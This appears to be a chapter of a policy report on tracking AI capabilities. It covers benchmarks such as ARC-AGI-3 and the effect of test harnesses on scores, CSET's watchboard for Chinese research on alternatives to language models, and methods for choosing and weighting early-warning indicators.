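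The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests. It jointly estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, so it can compare two models that have no tests in common if other models have taken the tests of both. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, so the index is more useful for spotting a change in the pace of progress than for judging what a model can do.

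Both trackers suit systems that read instructions and write text or code. RoboJEPA, Meta's robot model, cannot take METR's tests. If a similar model improved greatly next year, neither chart would show it. METR also warns that time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and that AI does worse on messy tasks than on the tidy ones in METR's collection.

Tests of robot control are less mature. Laurente-Ticong describes one in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, which the company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100, which includes credit for unfinished jobs. It completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot perfectly around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into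 the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

Test conditions affect results here too. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with new software that let it adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting in between. The average computing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

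Neither tracker measures continual learning (learning after release), because every test run starts afresh. A ministry that wanted to follow it would have to commission a test lasting weeks. A well-developed series of tests already exists for learning from a few examples.

### The ARC-AGI tests

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test of an ability that language models were said to lack. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with red. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, and memorised answers don't help because every puzzle is different.

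According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first contest in 2020 with a score of about 20 per cent. Similar programs led for the next three years, while larger language models made little progress. In 2024 competitors reached 53.5 per cent by training a neural network further on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then showed that language models could solve such puzzles if they reasoned before answering.

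ARC Prize, the American foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes. AI systems' scores rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to over 90 per cent in 2026.

Part of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it which colors the numbers stood for. The foundation infers that the training data contained many ARC puzzles. It believes developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer a test of unfamiliar problems.

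ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score for each level is roughly

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of moves a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the AI system used. A system that takes 20 moves where a person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a system gets only a small bonus for beating the human figure.

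ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose, a small image network | 12.58% | Preview with three hidden games |
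| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's memory features |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

The newest result is GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that ARC Prize confirmed the score but that users have pointed out flaws. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

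### Why one model has two scores

The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company. After each move, the model loses its private reasoning and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness lets the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long, as OpenAI's own products do.

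ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level with OpenAI's memory features, but never more than 62.7 per cent on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with memory and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

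The better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The lower figure is roughly $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Models should be compared on their standard scores. The Next Web admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, achieved with memory features, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large rise. A government that wants to know what people can do with a model should look at the 99.9 per cent, because users will have the memory features.

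A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. Researchers at Duke University built one for a few of the public games, and it contained strategies its human designers had worked out. On one game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own software, but no independent group has confirmed it.

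### What a failed test can prove

In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of work on these tests, concluded from the preview that even systems good at fixed puzzles could not learn on their own. Six months later, Astra with its memory features used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before that result, a ministry could reasonably have taken the survey's conclusion as a sign that AI needed a different approach.

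The low scores were partly due to the harness. In July OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent just by switching on the memory features. OpenAI had an interest in that result, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large effect on the hidden games too. Astra was also a stronger model, as its standard score shows.

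Failure on a new test is weak evidence for another reason. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, describes its tests as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Current models were therefore likely to fail on launch day whether or not their approach had a future. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that language models can never learn this way. If they can't, they will certainly fail the new test. If they eventually can, they still have a 90 per cent chance of failing it at launch. After the failure, the analyst's estimate should be

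0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53 per cent

which is hardly a change. If models that could eventually learn this way had only a 30 per cent chance of still failing two years later, a failure then would raise the estimate from 50 to 77 per cent. The analyst should also check that the models had their normal memory and tools.

Seeing a rival approach pass the test under the same conditions would help, though even that can mislead. The preview was won by StochasticGoose, a system that wasn't a language model. It learned which moves changed the screen and tried many of them. Its lead lasted about a year.

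ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own. When the testers let it run code, it built search and planning programs for individual games. Supporters of world models and program synthesis had expected that kind of work to require their own systems, so Astra's method is some evidence against the view that a separate approach will supply the missing abilities.

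Passing the test also proves less than it seems to. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the games but could not load the laundry. ARC Prize does not call it AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. TecStudio reports that Astra's users complained of odd questions and repeated steps in long tasks, and that it scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of programming tests.

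### Comparing unlike subfields

Robots and theorem provers have no test in common, so analysts who want to compare them need a broader scale. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators. They cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Experts described five levels for each ability, with level 5 meaning full human equivalence, and placed the best AI systems at level 3 for language and level 2 for manipulation.

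A minister can understand those levels quickly, but each is so broad that AI can progress for years without reaching the next one. The OECD also set the ratings in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. It published the scales as a trial version because AI researchers and psychologists still need to agree on them. A later measure, described in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, compares the AI levels with what different occupations require. The OECD says this measure shows exposure to AI and does not predict job losses.

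Technology readiness levels rate a particular technology, whereas the OECD's manipulation score rates an ability and would rise whichever technical approach produced a better robot. NASA introduced the nine levels, which run from a basic principle (1) through a laboratory test (4) and a prototype in real use (7) to proven everyday use (9). *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) applies them to AI. It gives each technology several ratings, because a system that does one narrow job may be ready long before a general one.

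Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) updated the ratings for the European Commission and asked a panel of specialists to review them. Their paper, *AI Watch*, plots readiness against generality. A line that stays fairly flat as the job becomes more general suggests a promising technology, while a sudden drop shows the level of generality at which the hard problem arises. The table applies the method to two subfields, using rough, illustrative ratings.

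| Generality | Machine-checked proof | Readiness | Household robots | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Check a proof written in Lean | 9 | Vacuum a floor | 9 |
| Medium | Find a proof of a new theorem stated in Lean | 7 | Put away common objects in an unfamiliar room | 4 |
| Broad | Find and check answers in any profession | 2 | Do all the housework in any home | 2 |

Proof systems look better in the middle of the range, and the robots' drop from 9 to 4 correctly reflects the difficulty of grasping objects. But the result depends on the choice of jobs. If the medium job for robots were moving standard boxes around a warehouse, the rating would be 9 and the drop would disappear. Assessors can also disagree about whether a robot that succeeds half the time in a laboratory has passed a laboratory test. The levels only give a ranking, so averaging them isn't meaningful, and the step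 from 3 to 4 can't be assumed to equal the step from 8 to 9.

For neglected fields, the choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chose theirs partly by how much research was under way. Their list includes expert systems, translation and self-driving cars, but not brain-inspired chips or evolutionary search. Readiness levels also favour old technologies by design. In 2010, hand-designed vision systems would have scored far above the neural networks that beat them two years later.

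### Measuring routes that are still young

A new approach usually scores badly at first. Its few researchers have had little time to tune it, can afford only small experiments, and run it on chips and tests better suited to competing approaches. How quickly its performance improves with more computation or data is therefore more informative than its current performance.

Suppose the ministry's cheaper training method makes errors on 60 per cent of a hard set of images in its smallest run, 48 per cent with ten times the computation and 38 per cent with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase multiplies the error by about 0.8. Ordinary training already has an error rate of 20 per cent with the computation used in the largest of those runs, but each further tenfold increase multiplies it by only 0.95. If both trends continue, the new method catches up after *n* more tenfold increases, where

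38 × 0.8^*n* = 20 × 0.95^*n*

This gives an *n* of about 3.7, or roughly 5,000 times as much computation. A table of current scores would have shown the new method far behind and left out the reason to keep watching it.

The forecast is fragile because three results cannot rule out a floor on the new method's error rate like the one that limits RoboJEPA. A curve that levels off at an error rate of 20 per cent fits the same three results to within about one percentage point, and on that curve the new method never catches up. A fourth run, ten times larger again, would help to distinguish the two curves. The original curve predicts an error rate of about 31 per cent for that run and the one that levels off predicts about 33, so the ministry would need enough test images to measure a difference of two points reliably.

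The slope against data is measured the same way, by counting how many examples each method needs to reach a fixed score. This slope matters most for robots, because their experience is expensive to collect. ARC-AGI-3 uses a version of this measure when it counts moves to compare how much experience people and machines need.

Smooth measures also show progress earlier than counts of completed tasks. A robot that misses a cup by one centimetre and one that misses by a metre both fail, but the first is much closer to success. RoboJEPA's prediction error was already falling along a regular curve in models too small to push an object to a target. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity for language models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity can't be used to compare language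 models with a route that doesn't predict text, but each route can have its own smooth measure.

An analyst should also ask whether the new method keeps its advantage on tasks its inventors never used, since the Duke harness shows how badly a tuned system can transfer. The fairest trial gives the new method and the standard one the same data, computation and time for tuning. Testing three sizes of run costs little more than testing the largest alone. If the runs cost £1,000, £10,000 and £100,000, the two smaller ones add 11 per cent to the cost, and they let the ministry see how results change as the runs get larger.

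## A case study: tracking China's research on alternatives to language models

The best-developed argument that a neglected approach could lead to strategic surprise is about China. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and Huey-Meei Chang have made this argument with several colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown centre that funded the early work on the Map of Science. They argue that American companies have focused almost entirely on language models while the Chinese state also funds other approaches, so China could reach general AI first if language models stall. Their evidence comes from a database, keyword searches, scientists' statements and government plans, the same materials a ministry's scanning team would use.

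### The study of AI and the brain

In *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), Hannas, Chang and colleagues described a national effort in three fields: AI modelled on the brain, the mapping of the brain's connections, and brain-computer interfaces, which link a living brain to a machine. They found 30 institutions working in these fields, with an average founding year of 2013. The average for China's new AI colleges and institutes was 2017, which they took as a sign that the interest in brains came first. They called the comparison imperfect, but it is weaker than that suggests, because the records of AI colleges began only in 2015, so their average could not have been as early as 2013.

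They also sent a survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers and received 49 complete replies. Of those who answered, 74 per cent thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI, here meaning intelligence equal to a human's or better. About half of them worked on brain-inspired AI. The low response rate makes the 74 per cent figure a poor guide to Chinese opinion.

Hannas and colleagues found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent, but they still urged the United States government to set up a central body of open-source specialists to monitor Chinese technology. They have repeated that recommendation in later work, so it does not depend on what they have since said about language models.

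### How the watchboard worked

Two years later, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried to build a small version of such a system themselves. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, they called it a "watchboard", a tool that alerts analysts when signs of progress towards a defined goal appear.

The study started with a list of about 30 Chinese institutions, then added Chinese researchers who had spoken at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese journals. The names went into spreadsheets that fed a relational database, which can link a scientist to an employer, a city and co-authors.

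They then wrote three lists. Two contained indicators, such as larger budgets, recruitment from abroad, the "disappearance" of important researchers, and a rise in the breeding of laboratory monkeys. The third contained keywords in Chinese and English, which the team planned to limit to 100–200 terms. Software periodically searched the database, CSET's large collection of research papers, and internet and news sources for the keywords, and people who read Chinese sorted the matches. The team insisted that data science could not replace these readers, since most of the useful material was in Chinese and full of errors and variant names.

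A keyword list finds only what its writers thought to include, so the four papers on the ministry's imaginary training method would have set off an alert only if they happened to contain a listed term. The list also included "cyborg" and "brain transplant", which probably produced more false alarms than warnings. The larger problem was that nobody had agreed on what progress towards general AI would look like, so the watchboard could show who was working on general AI but not how close they were to it.

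### One find and one miss

Hannas and colleagues reported two early trials. The first looked at Xiamen University, which a 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects had dropped from its list. In 2021 their searches found a new AI institute there, staff who spoke of AGI as a goal, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. They admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme, but thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference". The trial is hard to count as a success on those terms, because they would have reached nearly the same conclusion whether or not they had found a programme.

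The second trial was a miss, and the team deserves credit for publishing it. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a joint platform for general AI. The team had not anticipated Wuhan's role, although the signs were in its own data. A school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 than any other organisation in the country. The team had also collected figures on 118 government grants for research on AI and the brain, which averaged about $116,000. It excluded two larger grants from the average as outliers. Both had gone to scientists at a Wuhan university, and one was worth $10.2 million, nearly 90 times the average.

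Removing outliers is normal when describing a typical grant. A scanning team is looking for unusual grants, so it should find out what each outlier is before discarding it.

The team estimated that about 11 people, most of them linguists, could run a working version. It offered to give its methods to any non-commercial organisation in the United States or an allied country, but wrote that no intelligence agency was suited to own the system and that nobody wanted to create a new agency. The pilot never became the national service its builders intended. *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) still listed the lack of a reliable system for tracking China's AI among the lessons of DeepSeek's success.

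### The "monoculture" argument

Hannas, Chang and colleagues used this mapping in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) to argue that Western developers will be badly placed to switch if language models fall short of general AI. They wrote that language models have faults in reasoning and accuracy that making them larger will not fix, yet Western companies have invested so much in them that research risks becoming a "monoculture" and American universities find it harder to pursue anything else. China also develops language models, but its government backs other approaches too.

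The evidence includes government plans and statements by leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's achievements in language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who designs language models, expects further gains from scaling but does not think it guarantees general AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-like and embodied intelligence, and in 2024 one of its districts published a three-year plan for embodied AI.

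For the third part, the team searched the research literature for papers published since 2021, with mainly Chinese authors, that used terms for both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's collection and 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A specialist reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of Chinese research on the problems that keep language models from becoming general.

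Hannas and colleagues recommended that the American government and other institutions support several approaches to general AI, and that the United States take seriously the need to monitor Chinese research through open sources.

### What the papers can and cannot show

The 24 papers show that some Chinese scientists see faults in language models and are working on remedies, but not that China's research is more varied than America's, because nobody ran the same search on American papers. Hannas and colleagues begin with Western critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, and observe that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of foreign experts. An analyst in Beijing could compile a similar list of American papers and use it to issue the same warning about the United States moving beyond language models.

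Many of the highlighted papers are also ordinary research on language models, such as "A Survey on In-context Learning" and "Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning of Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models". One is about using ChatGPT in economics. Judging by their titles, only about seven of the 24 propose something else: three are about brain-inspired networks, two are about other ways of learning, one is about an optical chip, and one is about an agent that acts in a three-dimensional world. Most of the others adapt, improve or test language models.

 

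Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who founded the language model companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI respectively, both helped write a paper on controlling the text a language model produces. The paper is better evidence of how Chinese developers improved language models than of a search for a replacement.

The search terms were also biased in the other direction, since they would not have matched a paper on spiking networks that never mentioned language models. The method therefore probably missed much of the research it was meant to find. Because there were errors in both directions and no count of all Chinese AI papers, the 24 examples cannot be used to estimate what proportion of Chinese AI research explores alternatives to language models.

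### Plans and money

The government plans are stronger evidence because they show what officials want, but they also show how much officials want language models. In the part of Beijing's 2023 plan that covers general AI technology, four of the five items concern language models and the fifth covers all the new paths together. Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that resources in China, as elsewhere, were focused mainly on methods based on big data and heavy computing.

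Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knows exactly what China spends. He estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of government spending on AGI might go to alternatives, based on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents. Counting items can give a badly misleading estimate. If a plan had six items for language models at 10 million yuan each and four for alternatives at 1 million each, alternatives would make up 40 per cent of the items but only 6 per cent of the money. The estimate also leaves out private companies, and Hannas offered no comparable figure for the United States, where investors have put billions of dollars into world models and robots.

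The purpose of the spending is also in doubt. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) think in *Embodied AI* that smart robots could help China with a sluggish economy and an ageing population, and mention a lead in AGI as another possible benefit. A government with those problems would have reason to pay for robots even if it expected language models to reach AGI first.

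Political control is another possible motive. Hannas and colleagues suggest that officials favor Zhu's approach partly because he promises an AI with built-in values, whereas language models are hard to censor. If so, state backing is weak evidence of which route works best.

### The claims about reasoning

The January 2025 paper's view of reasoning has not held up well. Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and that step-by-step methods like the one behind o1 improve results without supplying a "reasoning engine". A note in the paper said the best AI systems scored around 30 per cent on the ARC puzzles, against 80 per cent for people. Competitors had already beaten 30 per cent in 2024, and language models have since done far better on a harder version.

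A defender could reply that the claim was about how the models work, and that good scores do not prove the models contain a reasoning mechanism. This is a fair scientific point, but it weakens the warning, because the monoculture argument holds only if language models cannot do something that another approach can.

The complaints about false answers and poor understanding of the physical world have held up better. Language models still make confident mistakes and struggle with household tasks in simulations.

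### Language models and their rivals since 2025

The Chinese advance that shocked Washington was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, released in the same month as the CSET paper. A note in the paper names eight Chinese developers of large models that are pursuing general AI, and DeepSeek is not among them. Hannas and colleagues later concluded that China may find other routes through better algorithms. That is reasonable, but R1 is evidence for watching Chinese research closely rather than for watching alternatives to language models.

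Chinese language models have continued to do well. In September 2026 Xiaomi cited a comparison of openly released models in which its own came first, ahead of Zhipu's and Moonshot's. The leading American models still scored higher.

The brain-inspired programme has moved closer to language models. In September 2025 the Institute of Automation described SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that borrow ideas from spiking networks. Its developers built the smaller one from an existing Alibaba model and reported that it took less than a hundredth as long to begin answering very long prompts. This speedup could matter for chip controls if others confirm it, but it improves language models rather than offering an alternative way to reach general AI.

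Embodied AI has gained the most political support. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, trace that support from the Beijing plan of 2023 to the national government's work report in March 2025 and a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that October. Yet the same documents often treat a language model as part of the robot. In 2023 the industry ministry called for a humanoid "brain" based on large AI models, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming has said that a language model can serve as that brain. Hannas and colleagues describe embodied AI as a "complement or alternative" to large models. The distinction matters to a strategist because a complement would strengthen a country that already leads in language models.

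*Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report from the German think tank MERICS, provides an outside check on progress. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world's output. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. Most were doing limited jobs in small trials, and many of the impressive videos showed robots following a script or controlled by a remote operator. The manufacturers relied on the American company Nvidia for chips and software, and looked to American research for advances in the robot's "brain".

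Price is another obstacle. An average Chinese humanoid robot costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that one would become worth buying at 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year. If the robot does only half a worker's job, the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan, unless it works longer hours.

These figures suggest a different surprise from the one CSET describes. China could make cheap, useful robots sooner than other countries expect, using AI similar to that in American robots. Labour and trade ministries should prepare for that possibility whether or not it has anything to do with AGI.

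### The Wuhan plan

Wuhan is the closest thing to a full-scale test of the alternative route. Hannas and colleagues describe two projects there, the first being the platform announced in 2021, which brings AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. The second is a "large-scale social simulator" from an institute that Peking University set up in 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The simulator places many artificial agents in a three-dimensional virtual city and uses data on people and public services to predict how they will behave. Its developers want it to help officials govern, and Hannas and colleagues believe the AI is also meant to become more intelligent through contact with real life.

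Version 1.0 existed by October 2024. In early 2025 China's main science funding body included simulations of this kind in its guide for AGI research, which confirms state support. Evidence that the system is becoming more intelligent is much weaker. The Wuhan AI Computing Center reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024, but that number measures how many customers the center has, and a city could use AI everywhere without producing a more general form of it.

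The centre also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large generative model inspired by OpenAI's GPT-3, with a claimed 100 billion parameters. Researchers in Wuhan are therefore testing a mixture of large models and other methods. To show that contact with the city makes a difference, the developers would need to compare their system with an identical one that had learned only from stored data, using problems new to both.

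### The long-term reply

The best reply is that two years is too short to judge this research. Zeng Yi's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has spoken of investing in brain-like AI for 20 years or more, and no result from 2026 can show that a plan of that length has failed. Hannas and colleagues argue that a directed strategy may beat the Western search for quick profits if success takes a long time. Their example is solar panels, an industry the Chinese government decided early this century to lead. China now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's panels.

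The solar panel example shows that Chinese officials can support an industry patiently until it dominates. But solar panels already worked when China began, and the task was to make them better and cheaper in large numbers. Nobody knows how to build general AI from spiking networks, so money and factories may not be enough. Humanoid robots are a closer match to solar panels, since China already makes most of them and cost is a large part of the problem. Governments can also fund the wrong technology for years, as Japan did for a decade with its Fifth Generation computer project.

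The reply does support monitoring. If a route might take 20 years, a government gains little by rushing to fund a rival programme, but a team of 11 could follow the research for a long time at modest cost.

### What a better study would compare

A fair test of the monoculture claim would apply the same method to both countries. Researchers could draw random samples of Chinese and American AI papers from the same years, written in Chinese or English, and remove the authors' names and employers. At least two specialists would then classify each paper by whether it improves language models, combines them with another method, or doesn't use them.

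Comparing the countries would require large samples. If a fifth of the papers in each country did not use language models, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between samples of 63 papers per country. With 1,000 papers per country, that margin would shrink to about 3.5 points.

The study would also compare funding by amount instead of by number of items, and include companies and private investors. To compare results, it would give Chinese and American systems the same tasks under the same conditions. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that the United States and its allies benchmark China's claims.

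Finally, the researchers would publish dated forecasts. They might give a probability that, by the end of 2030, a Chinese system without a language model will match the leading language models on a named set of tests, and another that a Chinese humanoid will do a full factory job at a worker's pace. Readers could then start to judge a 20-year bet long before it ends.

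## Turning early signs into warnings

The team behind the watchboard for Chinese AI had a record of the $10.2 million grant in Wuhan but set it aside as an outlier and did not expect the announcement there. An analyst can guard against such a miss by deciding in advance which events would matter, how much each should change the assessment, and at what probability to warn a minister.

### Choosing indicators before the evidence arrives

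Suppose the ministry's expert panel has kept the training method that needs less computation on its list. The analyst first defines the method as viable if, by the end of 2032, somebody uses it to match the leading language models on a named set of tests with a tenth of the usual computation. The analyst then asks specialists how likely each possible indicator is to appear within two years if the method is viable, and how likely if it is not. The table gives some invented answers.

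| Possible indicator | Chance if viable | Chance if not viable | Ratio | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly number of papers on the method doubles | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3 years |
| An unconnected group makes it work in a network of 50 layers | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2 years |
| A small language model trained this way matches an ordinary one | 60% | 3% | 20 | 9 months |

The ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly an indicator would count in the method's favour. A doubling of papers is weak evidence because fashion could also cause it. The small language model would be strong evidence, but it would give only nine months' warning, and export controls take two years to write. Indicators tend to be stronger the later they appear, so the ministry needs both early and late ones.

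Each indicator also needs a test and a deadline. The phrase "makes it work" leaves too much room for argument. A better version would require a group that shares no authors, employer or funder with the first three to publish code by 31 December 2028. The code would have to train a 50-layer network to within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary training on a named set of images. If these terms are written down in advance, neither supporters nor sceptics can later change the number of layers required.

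Measurements are better indicators than impressions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. A survey of those programmers would have wrongly shown a gain in speed.

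### Maps of which capabilities depend on which

Specialists can name more milestones than a ministry can watch. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to find the most informative ones, which they call canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

The organisers first ask experts for milestones on the way to an important event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know from their own work. A machine-learning researcher can say where today's methods fail, and a psychologist can say what people can do that machines cannot. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the map and vote where they cannot agree. Finally, they identify the canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing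 arrows and bottlenecks that developers cannot get around.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult in the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves, so they present the map as an illustration. They used it to propose three canaries. The first was *variable binding*, the ability to keep track of which thing fills which role, such as who gave the key to whom. They expected it to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was *flexible memory*, which they expected to enable continual learning. The third was the use of concepts that aren't visible in a picture, such as a person's intentions.

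The map has had mixed success since 2021. Continual learning is still difficult, which fits the idea that memory is a separate obstacle. But language models have solved olympiad mathematics problems, and the variable-binding canary gave no usable warning because researchers had no agreed test for when a model had learned to bind variables.

A deeper problem is the assumption that capabilities arrive in order. Cremer and Whittlestone base it partly on how mental abilities develop in people and animals, but AI has not followed that order. The models that solve olympiad problems could not get laundry into a simulated washing machine. Cremer and Whittlestone also suggested that sentiment analysis (telling whether a text is positive or negative) might be a canary for bots that manipulate voters. Less than two years later ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation, and OpenAI had got there by building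 larger general models instead of working through such skills one at a time. An arrow from one capability to another is more reliable when it describes engineering, as when a robot has to grasp a cup before it can put the cup away.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other limits. The next milestones could follow a canary too quickly for anyone to prepare, and a good map might help developers decide what to work on. The method also requires someone to have named the event already, so it cannot find a route nobody has thought of.

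### A map for the cheaper training method

A map for the ministry's imaginary method might have six milestones.

| Milestone | Needs | Unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| A. It works in networks of 50 layers | – | B, C, D |
| B. It matches ordinary training on large, varied pictures | A | – |
| C. It trains a small language model as good as an ordinary one | A | E |
| D. It runs efficiently on hundreds of chips at once | A | E |
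| E. Results keep improving steadily over a thousandfold increase in computation | C, D | F |
| F. A full-sized system matches the leading language models | E | – |

Milestone A comes first and has the most outgoing arrows, so it is the early canary. E is a bottleneck because every path to F on the map goes through it. Reaching E would be much stronger evidence than reaching A, but it would leave much less time to respond.

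The map also helps the analyst ignore successes that do not lead to a rival for language models. Success on large pictures (B) is one of these, but it might make headlines, and an analyst without a map could easily mistake it for the breakthrough.

The most likely mistake in drawing the map is leaving out an arrow. For example, a company might use the new method to train only part of an ordinary language model and get most of the savings without reaching C. Two specialists who draw the map separately and then compare versions are more likely to notice that path.

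### Updating on a sign

The analyst needs a starting probability that the method is viable, which can come from the success rate of similar lines of research. For example, if four of 80 neglected lines with loyal supporters and good results on small tests had succeeded, the analyst would start at 5 per cent.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. When a sign appears,

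new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if viable) / (chance of the sign if not viable)

Suppose an unconnected group makes the method work in a 50-layer network. The ratio for that indicator is 4, meaning the result is four times as likely if the method is viable as if it is not, so the odds that it is viable rise fourfold to 0.21. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.21 / 1.21, which is about 17 per cent. The method is still probably not viable.

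A month later, a large company hires five of the method's researchers. If there had been no new result, this hiring would also have been four times as likely for a viable method as for one that will fail. But the company may simply have read the paper, so the ratio has to be based on how likely the hiring was *given that the paper had already appeared*. If that probability is 60 per cent for a viable method and 40 per cent for one that will fail, the ratio is only 1.5. The odds rise from 0.21 to 0.32, which is a probability of 24 per cent.

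An analyst who treated the two signs as independent would multiply by 4 again and get 46 per cent.

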